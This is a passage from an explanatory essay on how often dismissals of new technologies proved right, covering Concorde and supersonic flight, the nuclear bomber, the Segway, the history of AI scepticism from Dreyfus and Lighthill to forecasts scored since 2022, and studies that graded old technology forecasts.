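Concorde could slow down over land to avoid the boom, but it was inefficient at subsonic speeds because a wing slender enough for supersonic flight performs poorly at lower speeds. *The Supersonic Conundrum*, an engineering essay, puts Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio below 11.5 even at its best subsonic speed, against 19 for the Airbus A380.

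The engines required a similar compromise. A modern subsonic engine drives a wide fan that pushes a lot of air backwards fairly slowly, which is quiet and saves fuel. At twice the speed of sound, an engine that wide causes too much drag. A narrower engine has to expel its exhaust faster, which makes it louder. For Boeing's aircraft, the FAA rejected a relatively quiet Pratt & Whitney engine in favour of a much louder one from General Electric.

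### Fourteen aircraft and two airlines

The manufacturers built 20 Concordes (Schools Wikipedia, *Concorde*, 2007). Six were for development and testing, and the other 14 went to British Airways and Air France, the national airlines of the countries that had paid for them. Service began in January 1976, from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro by way of Dakar. Flights to Washington began that year, and flights to New York in 1977. The airlines also flew to Singapore, Caracas and Mexico City, but dropped those routes within a few years and relied mainly on New York.

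Concorde cost about £1.3 billion to develop. Spread over 250 aircraft, that would have been about £5 million each, but over 14 it was £93 million each, and a Concorde was priced at £23 million. The British and French governments absorbed the loss. British Airways made an operating profit after it raised fares and aimed the service at wealthy travellers, who by the end paid more than $10,000 for a return ticket. A crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people, demand fell after the attacks of September 2001, and British Airways and Air France retired the aircraft in 2003. The Soviet Union's Tupolev Tu-144 had carried passengers for only about seven months.

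Regulation probably added to Concorde's commercial problems rather than causing them. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land in 1973, which certainly kept Concorde off routes such as New York to Los Angeles. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argues that the ban shrank the potential market and did much to delay supersonic travel's return. But no airline outside Britain and France bought a Concorde, although airlines could still fly it over the oceans, where its speed saved the most time.

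### The nuclear-powered aircraft and the Segway

Two years before he launched the supersonic programme, Kennedy cancelled another aircraft on similar grounds. The US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission had worked since 1946 on a nuclear-powered bomber that would be able to stay in the air for days. Scientists who reviewed the idea in 1948 thought it would take about 15 years and more than $1 billion. Charles Wilson, President Eisenhower's first defence secretary, later compared the bomber to a scrawny marsh bird that can fly but has little else to recommend it.

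Parts of the nuclear aircraft programme worked. Engineers in Idaho ran jet engines on a reactor's heat, and between 1955 and 1957 a converted bomber made 47 flights with a working reactor aboard, though ordinary fuel powered it. The main difficulty was that shielding heavy enough to protect the crew from radiation left less capacity for weapons. A crash could also have scattered radioactive material. By 1961 the programme had taken 15 years and about $1 billion, as predicted, but had not produced a nuclear-powered aircraft. Kennedy told Congress that a militarily useful one was still a very remote prospect. By then tanker aircraft could refuel bombers in flight, and missiles could reach the same targets without a crew.

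In December 2001 Dean Kamen unveiled his invention, the Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle that balances itself under a standing rider. He expected to be making 10,000 Segways a week within about a year. John Doerr, one of the investors, thought the company would reach $1 billion in sales faster than any before it. Sceptics asked who would pay about $5,000 to cover distances that people could walk or cycle. Jeff Bezos of Amazon liked the prototype he saw in 2000 but wondered whether cities would let people use it. San Francisco banned it from pavements soon after the launch.

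Segway had sold only about 6,000 machines by September 2003, when it recalled them all. It stopped making the original model in 2020, after selling about 140,000 in nearly 19 years. At the rate Kamen had planned, making that many would have taken 14 weeks. Police forces and tour companies were among the main customers. Ninebot, the Chinese company that bought Segway in 2015, has sold millions of electric kick scooters at a fraction of the price. The sceptics were right about Kamen's machine, but anyone who concluded that city dwellers would never ride small electric vehicles was wrong.

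### Supersonic flight since 2025

Supersonic travel may also return in a different form. In January 2025 XB-1, a test aircraft built by the American start-up Boom Supersonic, flew faster than sound over California. That June President Trump ordered the FAA to lift the overland ban. NASA's X-59, whose long, thin shape is meant to soften the boom to a thump, first flew in October 2025 and passed the speed of sound on 5 June 2026 (Hatfield, 2026, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*). A week later it reached its target speed and altitude (Cameron, 2026, *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone*). NASA plans to fly it over several American communities and ask people what they heard.

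On 30 June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a noise standard, according to Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*. An aircraft quiet enough to meet the standard could then fly at any speed. The administration wants the standard by mid-2027, according to King (2026), in *Trump Administration Wants New Noise Threshold For Supersonic Planes By Mid-2027*.

These changes could resolve Lundberg's and Shurcliff's objection without resolving Moss's. The X-59 carries only a pilot, and its test flights are about noise. In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, expected even an advanced supersonic airliner to burn at least 1.5 to 2 times as much fuel per seat-mile as a subsonic one. In 1999 the climate panel estimated that it would burn two or more times as much.

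Whether that is too much depends on the passenger. Suppose fuel costs $2.50 a gallon and a supersonic flight across the Atlantic saves three and a half hours. At Concorde's fuel consumption, the extra fuel costs about $525 a seat, or $150 for each hour saved. If a new design needed twice the 747's fuel, the extra fuel would cost about $135 a seat, or under $40 for each hour saved. Maintenance and the price of the aircraft would add to both figures, but many business travellers would pay the lower one.

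A dismissal on cost is therefore correct only while the prices and rules it assumes still hold. Cheaper fuel, richer passengers or a quieter aircraft could each weaken the case against supersonic travel, so even a correct dismissal needs checking again when conditions change. The critics of 1971 have been right for 55 years, far longer than their forecast had to hold for Congress to judge a programme that promised 500 aircraft by 1990. Even if a new airliner with several dozen business-class seats found buyers, the critics could still be right that supersonic flight would not become the normal way to travel.

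## Artificial intelligence, where the verdict changed with the date

From the 1950s until some time in the 2010s, people who dismissed the promises of artificial intelligence researchers were usually right. Since then they have usually been wrong, at least about what AI can do. Their case weakened because researchers changed their method, unlike the case against the supersonic airliner, which has lasted because it rests on the physics of drag.

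The field took its name from a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the name a marketing term that John McCarthy and his co-authors needed to tie together diverse problems and attract a funder. Their proposal conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Both the early promises and criticism were about that conjecture.

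### Simon's promises

Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. In 1965 he said that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do".

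The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists similar statements by other leading figures. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker, thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before 2000.

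All of these forecasts failed. A computer first beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, and in 1985 machines could do only a small part of human work. The forecasters could point to working programs. The Logic Theorist, by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic, and Arthur Samuel's draughts program had beaten a former champion of Connecticut. Simon assumed that harder tasks would only need more of the same methods.

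### Dreyfus at RAND

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came to study this work through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. RAND hired Hubert to evaluate its AI programme, which Newell and Simon led. Brey (2001) recounts that Newell and Simon vigorously criticised his evaluation.

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, began by comparing claims with results. Simon and Newell's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. One leading scientist had praised a computer's geometry proof as something the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Pappus had found it in about AD 300. US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years without getting good translations. Dreyfus repeatedly found quick success on easy tasks followed by a halt, and he compared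 calling this progress to saying that the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon.

Dreyfus used chess to explain the halt. A good player first notices that something on the board looks promising, such as an undefended rook, and only then works through the possible moves. Dreyfus called these steps "zeroing in" and "counting out", and programs could only count out. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining 35⁴ positions, or about 1.5 million. Looking eight moves ahead means examining about 2.3 trillion. Programmers used rules of thumb to skip unpromising moves, but Dreyfus argued that every known rule either discarded good moves or left too many positions to examine.

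He thought people escape the problem because they are dimly aware of the whole board, can tell what is essential, and can tolerate ambiguity. He believed that no digital computer could have these abilities, and he sorted intelligent tasks by how much each one depended on them.

| Kind of task | Dreyfus's examples | His view in 1965 | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Programmable | Right |
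| Simple formal systems | Draughts, routine logic, reading a typed page | Programmable | Right |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, harder proofs | Programmable only to a small extent | Right for about 30 years for chess and 50 for go, then wrong |
| Informal activity | Translating natural language, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Beyond any digital computer | Right for about 50 years, then wrong |

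Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even at amateur level, but he soon lost to one, MIT's Mac Hack, in 1967. Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a long rebuttal in 1968, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. One chapter, headed "Liars?", dealt with the charge that Simon had hidden his difficulties. But over the following decades, Dreyfus's pessimism proved far more accurate than Simon's timetable.

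Dreyfus accepted that thinking machines were possible, since he called the human brain the only existing prototype of the machine that informal tasks required. He also quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had wondered whether engineers could build a machine that worked with patterns and loose resemblances instead of doing one exact calculation after another. Dreyfus concluded that digital machines were near their limit and that researchers would have to abandon them to build such a machine.

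### Lighthill and the funding cuts

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of AI. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he described his survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, pointed out that Lighthill named many researchers he had consulted but did not refer to any specific papers.

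Lighthill may not have been entirely independent either. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, finds that the council gave him a preliminary steer, and that he believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs when researchers at Edinburgh were pressing it to buy an American computer.

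Lighthill's survey divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or working out a chemical's structure. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B was the "bridge" between them, which he identified with building robots that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job. He found "rather respectable progress" in A and C, though less than researchers had expected, and more serious disappointment in B.

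Many of his detailed judgements were accurate for 1973. He wrote that machines were getting good at reading print but that handwriting was incomparably harder for them, and that work on speech recognition and translation had gone very badly despite the money to be made from it. Like Dreyfus, he stressed that the number of possibilities a program must search grows explosively. His long-range forecast was less accurate. According to the summary *Lighthill report*, he expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, brain modelling would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the bridge.

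After Lighthill's survey came out, the British government ended support for AI research at most universities. According to the introduction to an online edition of the survey, the academic establishment's loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme began with a meeting in September 1982 and became part of the Alvey Programme, a government computing initiative that Britain launched after Japan announced its own. The United States had made a similar cut earlier, drastically reducing funding for machine translation after a committee of seven scientists criticised it in 1966.

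Britain therefore lost about ten years of work in the field, along with some of its researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, who earned his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s and later pioneered neural networks, had trouble finding funding in Britain and moved to the United States. But the cuts probably delayed today's AI by much less than ten years. Most of the work that lost funding relied on hand-written rules, which is not how current systems work, and the computers of 1973 were far too slow for the method that replaced it.

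The way Lighthill divided the field may have been a worse mistake than his assessment of its progress. He approved of research on neural networks but put it in category C, as a way of testing theories about the brain. Today's AI uses neural networks to do the practical work of category A, so it grew out of the kind of bridge between the two categories that he expected to disappear.

### How researchers got round the objections

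Computers got better at chess by counting out possible moves more effectively. If computer speed doubled every two years between 1965 and 1997, machines became about 65,000 times faster. With 35 possible moves in each position, that would let a program look only about three moves further ahead. Programs also skipped branches that could not affect the final choice, which at best doubled how far ahead they could look. Together with better ways of scoring a position, these gains were enough to beat the world champion. People do not play this way, as Dreyfus said, but he was wrong to think that a machine had to play as they do.

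Language needed a different approach, the neural network, which is a long series of simple calculations containing billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network predicts the next word of a text, and the training program changes the numbers slightly to make the correct word more probable. After enough repetitions, the numbers contain much information about grammar, facts and meaning that nobody wrote down as rules. In a 2018 lecture, Hinton said the best system started with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" and that the knowledge it ended up with "wasn't put in by people" (quoted in an excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test*, Fortune, 2026).

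Dreyfus had come close to this idea. He quoted the researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who complained that programs could recognise patterns only by using features a person had chosen, and called learning to generate new features the most important kind of learning. He knew of a program that partly did this, but thought it still worked by rigid enumeration.

He was therefore right that handwritten rules would not be enough for ordinary language, but wrong to attribute this limit to digital computers, since neural networks run on digital chips. Like Rutherford with nuclear reactions, he assumed the methods he knew were the only ones possible.

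### Forecasts scored since 2022

Recent dismissals of AI are often too vague to grade as right or wrong. Bender writes that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Someone could agree with her and still expect language models to prove new theorems. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) quotes the magazine *n+1* calling the word "intelligence" the industry's foremost feat of marketing. No test result could refute that claim, because it is an opinion about a word.

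Numerical forecasts are easier to judge. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, including experts in AI or other fields and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known.

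AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Language models also did better than forecasters expected on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Superforecasters had given the four results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

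The superforecasters' probabilities implied at most a 2.3% chance that all four results would happen, because four events together cannot be more likely than the least likely of them. Multiplying the probabilities gives about one chance in 32,000 for the superforecasters and one in 500 for the experts. These figures exaggerate the error because they assume the results were independent, when the same improvements in language models lay behind all of them.

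The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to get much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored later forecasts, including Todd's own, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The table combines these results with the tournament's. FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. The time horizon, which the evaluation group METR publishes, is the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

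| Forecast, and when people made it | Forecasters | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics olympiad gold (2022) | Superforecasters | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| The same | Domain experts | 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores (2022) | Superforecasters | 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% chance | All three happened |
| The same | Domain experts | 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% chance | All three happened |
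| AI solves a major open mathematics problem (December 2024) | Over 1,000 AI researchers | Around 2054 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (2025) | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 (2025) | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
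| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters | None | None |

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would make rapid progress in the field, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, called the forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. The problem concerned the equations of fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had put the chance of a Millennium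 solution by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

Todd gives two reasons for having been too cautious. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts assumed it would partly slow again. Todd had also expected test scores to rise by equal steps, but they tend to multiply at first. A model that has gone from 2% to 4% is more likely to go from 10% to 20% in a similar time than from 10% to 12%.

Some forecasters did expect too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI research being automated during 2027 and quickly leading to superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. Todd's estimate is 70% to 90%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI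 company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd had argued in early 2025 that AI might well match people's general abilities by 2030, and so had a reason to find that sceptics were wrong. But the forecasts are on record, and Todd reports making some embarrassing ones too. The period covered is a more important limitation. A similar count for 1957 to 1975 would have shown the enthusiasts doing much worse than the sceptics, so results from 18 months of fast progress do not establish that sceptics will be wrong next time. Most of these questions also concern tests with easily checked answers, where AI has improved fastest.

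### What sceptics still get right

Simon's 1965 forecast is still literally false, because machines cannot do all the work that people do. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Anthropic's newest models "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. That standard excludes physical work and dealing with people, and Mollick still finds important areas where the models fall well behind.

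A high place in a ranking of test scores is weak evidence that a model can do an office job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on ordinary office tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that published the results. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead its own index of AI capabilities.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI completes freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best system's success rate was 2.5% when the test came out and has since reached 15.8%. Sceptics can point out that AI still fails at five projects in six, and enthusiasts that its success rate has risen sixfold. Another such rise would bring it close to 100%, although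 the last projects are probably the hardest.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make the best current case for expecting slow change. They accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations adapt will determine how fast society changes. If AI finds new drugs faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find safe ways to shorten them. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

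Two of the three, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had made a similar argument in April 2025. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the Internet, which changed a great deal while remaining "normal" technologies. So far the economic figures support their view. Home computers and online shops also took decades to spread after they first worked.

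The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions records many cases of people expecting change too soon. The investor Vinod Khosla predicted in 2012 that technology would replace 80% of what doctors do within a decade. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, hoped that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. The anonymous site *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August 2026, and only the olympiad gold medal, which the superforecasters of 2022 had thought very unlikely, had come true.

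Neither site can show how often enthusiasts are wrong. The Ledger picks the loudest predictions, and the Archive accepts only forecasts that have failed or are still open. The Archive therefore selects on the outcome, as Cerf and Navasky's collection did, but with the opposite bias.

The Archive's entry on Hinton also mixes up whether radiologists are still needed with how well AI reads scans. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The Archive counts this as false because the United States now has more radiologists than before. The increase shows he was wrong about the profession, but it does not measure AI's accuracy.

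### Three claims about AI

Arguments about AI often mix three claims: that it will not become very capable, that it will not change society soon, and that it will not be dangerous. Forecasters who doubted AI's abilities have mostly been wrong since 2022, though not about every kind of work. Those who expected little change in the economy by December 2026 have been right. Whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe is still unknown, because the most important forecasts run to 2100.

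A well-known remark by Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, is an example of the third claim. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, meaning that the danger was too remote to work on. He was not sceptical about what AI could do. The Archive lists him among the failed enthusiasts for saying in 2016 that AI could probably soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second.

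Ng's comparison implied that there would be plenty of warning. Mars has no inhabitants, and billions of people could not move there without anyone noticing in time. AI has advanced with less warning than that. Three years before AI reached olympiad gold, skilled forecasters put the chance at about one in forty, and less than two years before OpenAI published the Millennium solution, the typical researcher expected such a result to take thirty years. Ng's assumption about timing therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2015. Progress since then has not proved that capable AI will be dangerous, though his comparison gave no reason to think it would be safe.

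A simple calculation separates the two questions. Suppose, to keep things simple, that only very capable AI could cause a catastrophe. Then

chance of catastrophe = chance that AI becomes very capable × chance of catastrophe if it does.

Take two people who both once thought very capable AI unlikely, but who disagreed about what it would do.

| Invented figures | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI becomes very capable | 5% | 5% |
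| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 2% | 40% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 0.1% | 2% |
| Overall chance once AI is very capable | 2% | 40% |

Both were wrong about capability, and both should now be twenty times as worried as before. They still disagree by a factor of twenty, because the news about capability did not change the second row. To settle that disagreement, they would need other evidence, such as how reliably people can control the systems and how well societies withstand misuse. Someone who was calm only because they thought AI would never work no longer has that reason, but someone who had separate grounds for thinking AI controllable still has those grounds.

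Expecting slow social change does not settle the third claim either. Kapoor and colleagues expect it but still want a broad set of defences against AI's risks, with more effort to make society resilient.

In the 2022 tournament, specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially from AI (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, barely changed either group's views. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared individual participants, it found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, although the experts as a group had given higher probabilities to the AI results that later happened. The accuracy scores covered weapons and climate technology as well as AI, so this was only a rough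 test. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AI with general human abilities exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

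## What studies that counted forecasts and warnings found

Several researchers have collected large numbers of old forecasts and checked how many came true. Most of these collections consist of predictions that something would happen, so they measure excessive optimism better than wrongful dismissal. Pool's work on the telephone and *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), which built on it, each cover one successful technology, and neither reports how often forecasts were wrong.

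### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions from those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of doing so. General technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the particular field did not improve it. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

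Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions that things would stay the same. This is the finding most relevant to dismissals. If both kinds of prediction were right less than half the time, most predictions of no change were wrong.

Predictions of change and predictions of no change probably failed for different reasons. A prediction of change usually names a particular change, such as a flying car, and fails if something else happens instead, while a prediction of no change fails if any important change happens. Someone who expected Americans to go on crossing the country by train was wrong, but had not necessarily dismissed the aeroplane. Dismissals therefore probably failed less often than predictions of no change.

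### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 of the hundred passed.

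About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. The experts gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and excavation with nuclear explosives. Albright explains the difference by saying that computers and communications equipment had already been getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

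In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) thought Albright's method was reasonable but the score was hard to interpret. Many of the forecasts were ambiguous, and it is unclear how difficult they were because nobody had asked other experts in 1967 about the same hundred innovations.

Kahn and Wiener were clearly overconfident, though. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have given each of the hundred "very likely" innovations more than an 83% chance, so they should have expected at least 83 successes, but there were only 45.

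A sceptic who had dismissed all hundred innovations on the same list in 1967 would have been wrong about 45 of them, including about four in five of the computing and communications innovations. Many of the 45 were useful rather than transformative, so 45% is not an overturn rate. But the figure suggests that a technology serious forecasters expect has far better prospects than an average inventor's idea.

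### Scoring forecasts by their dates

A stricter method requires the event to happen close to the predicted year. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored about 300 forecasts this way, allowing an error of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would pass only if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead passed, compared with 14% of longer-range forecasts.

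This rule also counts a forecast as wrong if the event happens earlier than predicted, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters were too optimistic. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters who correctly predicted that a technology would arrive overestimated how long it would take as often as they underestimated it.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy then paid the same research firm to study forecasts looking at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 16 documents that Open Philanthropy chose for their rigour and relevance, including *The Year 2000* and reports by NASA and the United Nations. The firm's analysts extracted 761 usable forecasts and could check 435 of them, usually against at least two independent sources. A senior analyst reviewed each result.

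Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) passed. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead passed about as often (36%) as those for ten years ahead (34%). Technology forecasts passed 37% of the time and economic forecasts 19%.

The pass rate for long-range technology forecasts rose from 14% to 37% between the firm's two studies, although both used the same timing rule. The choice of documents can therefore more than double the result.

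Mullins also reports that 48% of forecasts based on numerical trends passed, compared with 16% of those based on expert opinion. However, nearly all 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, and some of its forecasts were odd. One predicted that the military would be using a lightweight rocket weapon for individual soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. The gap may reflect the faults of that report more than the weakness of expert judgement.

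Open Philanthropy concluded that it was hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and their wording was often too vague to grade. The RAND report, for example, predicted "reliable weather forecasts" by 1988 at the latest but didn't define "reliable". Open Philanthropy also found both studies' comparisons with random guessing unconvincing, because it is unclear what a random guess about such an event would be.

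### Military technology for 2020

The highest scores come from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, which assessed 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020, drawn from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the predictions independently, each covering only the subjects they felt qualified to judge. When the scientists disagreed, the researchers chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the most knowledgeable graders.

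A prediction earned full credit if any country had a tested prototype, or if the system was for sale or in use, even experimentally. Partly correct predictions earned partial credit. The average score was 76%, while 81% of predictions earned at least half credit and 89% pointed to a promising area of research. Under that last standard, a weapon that armies use counts the same as one that engineers are still trying to build.

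Predictions about sensors, networks and computing averaged 87% accuracy, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright had found a similar gap, and Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others.

### How the grading changes the score

The table orders the collections by score. One is H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations*. Paul Crabtree judged about 80% of its predictions at least partly right, according to Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*.

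| Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, more than ten years ahead | Happened within 30% of the predicted interval | 14% |
| 16 documents, 1964–2000 | The same | 35% |
| Kahn and Wiener's hundred, 1967 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | about 45% |
| American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to it | under 50% |
| Military technology for 2020 | Existed somewhere, with partial credit | 76% |
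| Wells's *Anticipations*, 1901 | At least partly right | about 80% |
| Military technology for 2020 | Still a promising area of research | 89% |

Forecasts generally scored higher under more lenient standards. Of 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, 12 (38%) passed Mullins's strict rule, while Albright's panel passed 45%. The comparison is inexact because Mullins's selection also covered subjects other than technology.

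Leniency cannot explain the whole spread, because a cautious forecaster who predicts, for example, that the population will grow can easily outscore an adventurous one. Cold Takes, a blog on forecasting and the long-term future, reports that the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke each got about half their predictions right, while Robert Heinlein managed about 35%. Although Asimov and Clarke scored about the same, the blog's author thought Asimov's correct predictions were much less obvious.

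### The dismissals that these collections leave out

A list of technologies that forecasters expected cannot include the ones they thought impossible or never considered, so researchers have to look for those elsewhere.

Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, examined the sales of "breakthrough technologies" selected by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. Few of them had large markets by 2017. Funk counted twelve technologies with sales above $10 billion, and the magazine had selected only four of them. Three of the eight it missed had sales above $100 billion. Funk thinks the editors paid too much attention to new science, when many large markets grow from other kinds of improvement.

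The editors may have thought well of all eight technologies they left off the list, so the omissions were not necessarily dismissals. An investor who relied on the magazine would still have missed them.

Some collections do contain a few negative predictions. Five of the 81 military forecasts denied that something would happen by 2020, and all five came from a single book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. One was that battlefield networks would not be able to distribute images. Another was that there would be no laser weapons on vehicles or aircraft, although the same collection includes a prediction that an airborne laser would be able to destroy an enemy aircraft. The published results do not score the five separately, and five forecasts are too few to give a useful rate.

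The same paper describes a better-balanced study of mental health care. In 1981 forecasters considered 18 possible developments, and predicted that nine would occur by 2011 and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) proved right. The share of dismissals that failed could have been anywhere from zero to 56% (five of nine), depending on how many of the five errors were among the negative predictions.

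### Eight hundred inventors who were told to stop

Åstebro and Koehler came closest to counting real dismissals. Analysts at the Canadian Innovation Centre graded 559 product ideas from A to E between 1989 and 1993. A D or E meant advising the inventor to stop. Years later, the inventors reported in a telephone survey whether they had ever sold the product.

The analysts had told 411 inventors to stop, and 15 of their ideas (3.6%) reached the market anyway. Of the 148 ideas with better grades, 45 (30%) reached the market. Only one of the 70 ideas graded E, the firmest rejection, reached the market (1.4%), compared with 14 of the 341 graded D (4.1%).

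Åstebro and Koehler also had results for 465 ideas that the centre assessed between 1994 and 2001. By then the analysts were rejecting a larger share.

| | 1989–1993 | 1994–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas the analysts rejected | 411 of 559 | 389 of 465 |
| Rejected ideas that reached the market | 15 (3.6%) | 26 (6.7%) |
| All ideas that reached the market | 60 | 40 |
| Share of those that the analysts had rejected | 25% | 65% |

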